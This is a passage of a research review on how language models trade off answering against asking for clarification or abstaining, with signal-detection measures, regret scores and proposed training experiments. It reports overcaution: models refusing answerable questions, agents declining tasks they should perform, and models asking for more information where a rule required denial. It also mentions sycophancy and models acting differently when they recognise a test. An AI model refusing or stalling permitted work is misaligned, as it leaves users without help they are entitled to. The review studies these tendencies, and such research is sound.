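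The evidence test used only 23 cases, and the differences in its results are uncertain. A model might also have closed a case based on other evidence still in the file. On 20 cases where the removed information probably didn't appear elsewhere, including some server incidents, the drop was 23 points after fine-tuning and only 5 after reinforcement learning.

Directly rewarding better reasoning didn't solve the problem. When Bi and colleagues added a judge's score for the quality of every answer to the reward, the model soon closed only 17% of the cases it should have closed. They suspect that the judge still ranked the attempts at a case when all of them were wrong, and that this made the model less likely to close cases. Counting the judge's score only when the decision was right prevented this drop, but accuracy rose by less than 4 points.

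### What carries over to untrained tasks

Training on maths can change how models respond to questions on other subjects. After Song and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with unanswerable maths problems, it refused 99% of unanswerable factual questions, compared with 9% after the standard training. It is unclear how well the training transferred, because they tested answerable questions only in maths. The model might have refused most answerable factual questions too.

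*Abstain-R1* provides a better check because one of its tests on unfamiliar questions included both answerable and unanswerable ones. The model refused 40% of the unanswerable questions, up from 30%, and 17% of the answerable ones, up from 15%. It therefore improved on unfamiliar questions, but much less than on questions similar to those used in training.

Learning to refuse a single question did not teach the *Abstain-R1* model to gather evidence in an investigation and decide when it had enough. When Bi and colleagues tested it on their accident and defect cases, it scored 27.9 for closure accuracy, below the 39.2 of the model it was built from. In 44% of its attempts, it never stated whether the case was closed.

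Li and colleagues' model asked for clarification on only 6% to 9% of general-knowledge questions in two collections it hadn't trained on. They interpret this as restraint, but they didn't measure how many of the questions were ambiguous. One collection contains questions people typed into Google, and in a dataset built from the same source, 79% are marked as ambiguous. The model may therefore have failed to ask for clarification in many cases where it was needed. The method also worked on other kinds of ambiguous question, but only after the researchers retrained the model on each kind.

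Bi and colleagues also tested their models on 141 cases from new areas, including highway accidents, pipelines, medicine and industrial faults. Overall closure accuracy rose from 50.6 to 61.7 after fine-tuning and to 67.0 after reinforcement learning. But most cases in some areas had a known cause, while most in others did not, so a model could score well by treating every case in an area the same way. Within individual areas, no model did clearly better than chance.

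## How to measure closure-seeking in a model

Psychologists usually measure a person's need for closure with a questionnaire. Webster and Kruglanski introduced the standard one, the Need for Closure Scale, in *Individual differences in need for cognitive closure* (1994). People rate how well 42 statements describe them. The statements cover five facets:

- preference for order, such as having a place for everything;
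- preference for predictability, such as wanting to know what to expect;
- decisiveness, such as quickly seeing the best solution to a problem;
- discomfort with ambiguity, such as disliking uncertain situations;
- closed-mindedness, such as rarely consulting many people before forming a view.

### Wanting an answer and being good at finding one

In 1997 Neuberg, Judice and West objected that the scale mixes separate motives. Roets (2007) reviews the dispute in *The need for closure concept disclosed*. Scores on four of the facets tended to rise and fall together, but decisiveness often correlated negatively with them. Neuberg and colleagues suggested that decisiveness reflects seizing and the other four facets reflect freezing, which Kruglanski and colleagues dismissed as speculation. In Roets's own tests, decisiveness predicted performance on both freezing and seizing tasks, which counts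 against Neuberg's interpretation.

Roets and Van Hiel's simpler explanation was that the decisiveness statements measured an ability instead of a wish, since someone who quickly sees the best solution may just be good at solving problems. They replaced the seven original statements with six about wanting a quick decision, and the resulting 41-item scale appeared to measure one thing. In *Item selection and validation of a brief, 15-item version*, they later shortened the scale by choosing three statements per facet, using answers from 1,584 people. When 93 people answered twice, a month apart, their scores correlated at 0.87 on the long version and 0.79 on the short one.

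*Understanding the relation between the need and ability to achieve closure* gives another reason to distinguish the need for closure from the ability to achieve it. Across six samples with 1,983 students in total, those with a stronger need tended to report less ability. The two can also be confused in models, since a model that answers an unclear request immediately may be biased toward answering or may be good at guessing what users mean.

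Roets also points out that several experiments on seizing first asked participants for a provisional judgment, so the results may partly reflect freezing on that judgment. A test of how soon a model settles on an answer should therefore not ask it for an interim one.

### Why questionnaires work badly on models

Researchers could give the 41 statements to a language model, but its ratings would probably reveal little about how it handles ambiguity. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 chat models standard personality questionnaires and five behavioural tasks, such as a card game that measures risk-taking. Only about 24% of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the direction found in people, about what chance would produce. Telling models to adopt an agreeable persona raised their self-rated agreeableness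 but barely changed their sycophancy. For the largest Qwen model, 82% of the links ran in the human direction, so self-ratings may be more informative for some models than for others.

Questionnaires written for people may cover the wrong things for models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) tested this with 300 new items about behaviour typical of language models, such as adding unrequested disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times. Their answers were highly consistent but correlated at only 0.09, on average, with people's ratings of the models' actual replies.

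Guardedness, which includes refusing ambiguous requests, is the most relevant of the five traits. Human raters judged it more reliably than the other four, but their ratings correlated at −0.14 with the models' descriptions of themselves. A model could therefore consistently describe itself as welcoming uncertainty and still answer every ambiguous question without asking for clarification.

Questionnaires are especially unsuitable for studying the effects of training. Han and colleagues found that chat models described themselves as more open and less neurotic than pretrained models did. A lower need-for-closure score after training could likewise mean only that the model has learned to describe itself differently.

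### Separating noticing from asking

Behavioural tests need to distinguish failing to notice an ambiguity from being reluctant to leave it open. In *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026), models could recognize ambiguous questions when told to judge them, but they typically answered more than 95% of the time when told to answer.

Signal detection theory provides a way to separate the two. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, explain that it applies wherever someone has to tell two kinds of stimulus apart. Here the two kinds are ambiguous and clear requests. If H is the share of ambiguous requests about which a model asks a question, and F is the share of clear ones, then

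sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)

bias = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)].

The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.85) is about 1.04 and z(0.1) is about −1.28.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Asks about ambiguous requests | 60% | 85% |
| Asks about clear requests | 10% | 30% |
| Sensitivity | 1.53 | 1.56 |
| Bias | 0.51 | −0.26 |

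Model B asks about many more of the ambiguous requests than Model A does, but it is hardly better at distinguishing them from clear ones. The models differ in bias, with A's positive value indicating a tendency to answer and B's negative value a tendency to ask.

A positive bias isn't necessarily a fault. In the first Giants example, asking was worth 0.9 and answering 0.2. Suppose answering a clear request is worth 1 and asking is still worth 0.9. Model B then gains 0.175 over model A on the average ambiguous request and loses 0.02 on the average clear one. Model B serves users better unless clear requests outnumber ambiguous ones by more than about nine to one.

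Real models can differ in the same way. In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent should carry out one task and decline or query the other. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 each got both tasks right in about 59% of the pairs. But Gemini passed 90.5% of the tasks it should have carried out and 65.4% of those it should have declined or queried, while Claude passed 76.5% and 79.0%. If every failure to act was a decision to hold back, Gemini's sensitivity was about 1.7 and its bias 0.46, while Claude's were about 1.5 and −0.04. Some failures to act were probably plain mistakes, which would make Claude look more cautious than it is.

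The same formulas can be applied to an earlier training result. When Li, Wu and Meng added a bonus for well-timed questions to a reward for the final answer, the model's bias fell from 1.55 to 0.12 and its sensitivity rose from 0.41 to 1.66. The bonus therefore made the model both more willing to ask and better at asking when a request was ambiguous.

Prompts may work differently. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) applied these formulas to refusals and found that system prompts changed how readily models refused more than how well they told dangerous requests from safe ones. This makes it more likely that the safety prompts in Handler and colleagues' medical tests mainly changed how willing the models were to hold back, though refusing a dangerous request is a different task from asking for clarification of a vague one.

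If a model never asks about clear requests, F is zero and z(F) is infinite, so researchers usually add 0.5 to each count of clarifying questions and 1 to each total number of requests. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) found that temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, changes both sensitivity and bias, so researchers should compare models at the same temperature. The formula also counts a model as insensitive if it detects an ambiguity but doesn't act on it, so researchers should also ask the model directly whether each request has more than one meaning.

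### A battery of tests

A leaning toward answering could come from several of the faults described earlier. Five tests would help separate them.

| Test | What changes | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Matched pairs | A word that makes the request clear or ambiguous | The response to ambiguity, apart from topic and difficulty |
| Graded ambiguity | How likely the favoured reading is | The point at which the model stops asking |
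| Evidence removal | Whether the decisive item or an unimportant one is missing | Whether the decision to commit depends on the evidence |
| Reversed order | The order of the same evidence | The extra weight given to what came first |
| Varied payoffs | The stated price of errors and questions | A leaning that the payoffs don't explain |

A matched pair might consist of "My cousin, a football fan, asks when the Giants last made the playoffs" and the same sentence with "sports fan" instead. The two sentences are the same length and require almost the same knowledge. Liu and colleagues built their pairs the same way, changing only the request, the environment or the available tools. An agent that always acts or always refuses gets no pair fully right.

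For graded ambiguity, researchers could tell the model that 50%, 60%, 75%, 90% or 99% of users who send a request mean the same thing. They could then fit the curve

P(ask) = 1 / (1 + e^(a(p − t))),

where p is the probability of the favoured reading. The steepness a indicates how sharply the model responds to that probability, and t is the point at which it asks half the time. If a wrong answer loses as much as a right one gains and a question has a penalty of 0.1, t should be 95%. A model that understands the odds but stops asking at 70% is settling too early.

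*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar curve to study when 44 open models choose to act. Each question describes a situation and a tool, and a simple rule scores how much the tool would help. If a room is two steps too dry, a humidifier that adds two steps of moisture scores +2, and an industrial dehumidifier that removes three steps scores −3. If the room is three steps too wet, the humidifier scores −2 and the dehumidifier +3. A model needs the same knowledge of the tools in both rooms, but the right answer for each tool reverses.

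The models responded to whether a tool helped or harmed, but hardly to how much. They also accepted neutral actions about as often as helpful ones. If models treat ambiguity the same way, they might ask as often at 60% as at 90%, and the fitted value of t would mean little. Researchers should look at the raw asking rates as well as the curve.

The evidence-removal test follows the one in Nautil, which compared removing decisive evidence with removing less important items. Without that comparison, a model that became more cautious whenever a file looked incomplete would seem to be weighing the evidence.

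The order test should have two versions, one in which the model reads all the evidence before it answers and one in which it also gives a provisional answer halfway through. If order affects the final answer in the first version, that could be seizing. A larger effect in the second would suggest freezing on the provisional answer.

But order can affect models for reasons unrelated to closure. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that the order of two options changed the choice in 30% of comparisons for GPT-4o-mini and 66% for Qwen2.5-72B. On opinion questions, three older models picked the first option 77% to 79% of the time, against about 37% by chance. Closure-seeking should make the order effect grow under pressure and shrink when errors have serious consequences, whereas a fixed habit of favouring the first option should keep the effect the same.

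The payoff test should also state the odds, and it should include cases where answering is best so that a model that always asks doesn't pass. Describing a serious consequence may not be enough to change behaviour. Liu and colleagues found that agents declined 63% of the time when a task would change something, for example by deleting a file, and 62% of the time when it only called for a report.

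### Regret as a measure of lost value

The battery shows which way a model leans but not how much users lose as a result, which regret measures directly. In the first Giants example, asking is worth 0.9, so a model that answers immediately and gets 0.2 has a regret of 0.7. A model that asks the right question and then two pointless ones gets 0.7, so its regret is 0.2.

Ta and colleagues applied this idea to whole conversations. A simulated user has one of several possible meanings in mind. The model earns 1 if it ends with the right one, minus a charge for the words it uses and penalties for faults such as irrelevant questions. Regret is the gap between its score and that of a reference program that knows the possible meanings and the questions that separate them. To compare easy and hard cases, they calculated

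normalized regret = (reference score − model's score) / (reference score − best immediate answer's score).

A value of 0 means the model matches the reference program, 1 means it does no better than answering immediately, and anything higher means it does worse. The table gives some of their results on general-knowledge questions.

| Model | Found the right meaning | Average turns spent asking | Normalized regret |
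|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84% | 1.4 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79% | 1.2 | 0.58 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 2.1 | 0.97 |
| K2-V2 | 39% | almost none | 1.02 |
| K2-Think V2 | 74% | 4.1 | 8.75 |

Llama 4 Scout found the right meaning about as often as GPT-4.1 but lost most of the benefit through long conversations and penalties. Its regret was close to that of K2-V2, which hardly ever asked anything. Regret alone therefore can't identify premature closure, because asking too much and too little can produce the same value. K2-Think V2's score depends mostly on how much is deducted for words, so a different deduction could change the ranking considerably.

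The benchmark also favours asking for clarification. Ta and colleagues made every meaning equally likely, although most real users may mean the same thing, and they kept only visibly ambiguous questions. Because the benchmark includes no clear requests, researchers can't calculate a model's bias from the results. A wrong answer also scores 0 instead of a negative number, which understates the harm of serious mistakes.

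When users contradicted themselves, Qwen 3.5 Flash asked questions for 2.3 turns instead of 1.1, yet it found the right meaning less often (67% against 71%). Grok 4.1 Fast had a normalized regret of about 0.7 on general-knowledge questions but 2.0 when it helped users choose a product. A regret score from one task may therefore be a poor predictor of how a model handles others.

### When a leaning counts as a trait

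A leaning should count as closure-seeking only if it appears across tasks. Models that settle too early on medical questions should also tend to do so on travel bookings and programming. Dong and colleagues did not find this consistency in models' bias, or readiness to act. Bias on the tool questions had almost no correlation with bias on three of four other benchmarks, and the positive correlation on the fourth depended on three models. Sensitivity on the tool questions did correlate with sensitivity on three of the four.

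Their training experiment complicates this. They made four models readier to act by altering the models' internal activity, then trained unaltered copies to give the same answers. The copies were also readier to act on all six outside benchmarks, with about the same ability to tell when they should. So models can have a general leaning towards acting, and training can change it, even if task-specific habits hide it when researchers compare different models. But these experiments concern acting, and answering "no" to a tool question closes it as much as answering "yes", so they don't show that a reluctance to leave questions open would spread in the same way.

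A trait should also persist when the question is reworded. Most of the models that Dong and colleagues tested leaned against using the tool, and nearly all still did when the researchers rephrased the question in five ways. The researchers also reversed the question, for example by asking whether using the tool would be a mistake, and found that four of 16 models mostly just preferred the word "no". *Represented but misread* (2026) concludes that bias is a property of a model and its prompt together. In one of its tests, a change of wording roughly halved the effect of a stated base rate on a version of Gemma 3.

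Closure-seeking could vary with the prompt and still be a trait of the model, since noise and deadlines also change how soon people settle on an answer. Researchers should check whether the same models remain the most inclined to commit under every prompt, even if all of them ask more clarifying questions under some prompts than others.

The leaning must also be independent of capability. Two releases of Mistral Small, both with 24 billion parameters, showed biases with opposite signs in Dong and colleagues' test, so size alone doesn't determine bias. In Liu and colleagues' test, a model that completed the ordinary half of a pair was, if anything, slightly less likely to hold back correctly on the other half. To control for capability in the battery, researchers could tell each model the intended meaning and keep only the questions it then answers correctly.

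Researchers could test for sycophancy by varying what the user seems to want. One version of a request might say that the user is happy to answer questions, and another that the user hopes for a quick reply. A model that asks questions in the first case and guesses in the second may simply be following the user's wishes. If it guesses too often in both cases, and also when advising on a stranger's problem, sycophancy is a less likely explanation.

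### Testing whether rewards cause it

Comparing finished models can't establish what made them lean toward answering, because they differ in size, training data and methods. A causal test would train copies of one model on the same requests with different rewards. The starting model should already ask clarifying questions and abstain some of the time, so that the rewards can make those behaviors more or less frequent.

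| Reward scheme | Right answer | Wrong answer | "I don't know" | Clarifying question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary grading | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0, and the conversation ends |
| Penalty for errors | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0, and the conversation ends |
| Whole conversation | 1 | −1 | 0 | −0.1, and the user replies |
| Control | Random | Random | Random | Random |

Researchers should run each reward scheme once on clear requests only and once on a mixture of clear and ambiguous ones. Otherwise they couldn't tell whether the reward or the choice of requests had changed the model. If the training uses mathematics, the test battery should use different material, such as medical advice, travel bookings and software requests.

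If binary grading causes closure-seeking, the copies trained with it should lean further toward answering on the new material than the other copies do, with little change in sensitivity. They should also resist later evidence more; if they don't, they are seizing on an answer without freezing on it. If sensitivity falls, training has made the model worse at using signs of ambiguity. If the leaning changes only in mathematics, the reward has produced a habit limited to that subject. If every copy changes equally, including the control, the cause is something they share.

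A large effect on the trained task may not generalize to other tasks. When Dong and colleagues trained models on the correct answers to their tool questions, accuracy on new questions of the same kind rose by 17 to 24 points. On other benchmarks, sensitivity and bias changed in different directions for different models, and by no more than they did after training on shuffled answers.

The experiment needs several training runs per scheme, because two runs with the same reward can produce different models. It would also need about 385 separate ambiguous requests for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the asking rate from 60% to 50%.

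### What could distort the results

Ambiguous test questions may share a feature that lets a model identify them. For example, if every clear request contains a date, a model can learn to ask for clarification whenever there is no date. *When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu et al., 2026) guards against a similar shortcut. Its questions include whether any paper at a conference has a certain phrase in its title. A complete list of titles can establish that none does, but some lists are complete only for the main track, so spotting the word "complete" isn't enough. A test of ambiguity could likewise include requests that contain a date but are still ambiguous.

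Fixed labels are also a problem. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) argues that the ambiguity a model can act on depends on what it knows. A model that has learned about only one team called the Giants can't be expected to notice that a question about them has two meanings. Researchers should first check that each model can answer the question when it is reworded to have only one meaning, and do this for both meanings.

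Using language models as judges can make a weak measure seem valid. In Contreras's study, models' descriptions of their own responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with model judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's ratings. The model judges' verbosity ratings also tracked word count much more closely than people's did. Measurements therefore need a sample of human ratings, especially for replies that hedge or ask a question while also giving an answer.

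Simulated users may be more patient and better informed than real ones, and a model may behave differently if it recognizes a test. A prompt that lists payoffs in points is obviously a test. Researchers could instead convey the same stakes through everyday details, such as a non-refundable ticket, and compare the results with those from anonymized real requests.

Some benchmarks with "closure" in their name or scores measure something other than closure-seeking. *ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) uses the word in its logical sense, for rules about whether to treat a missing fact as false or unknown. For example, a service missing from a record of approvals has no approval if the record is complete, but may have one if the record is incomplete. Min and colleagues similarly use "over-closure" for answering "no" on the basis of an incomplete list. That can look like premature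 closure, but it may also come from misreading what the list covers.

The models in *ClosureBench* often made the opposite mistake. When the stated rule required them to deny a request, Llama 4 Scout asked for more information 46% of the time, and four of the other five models did so more than 20% of the time.
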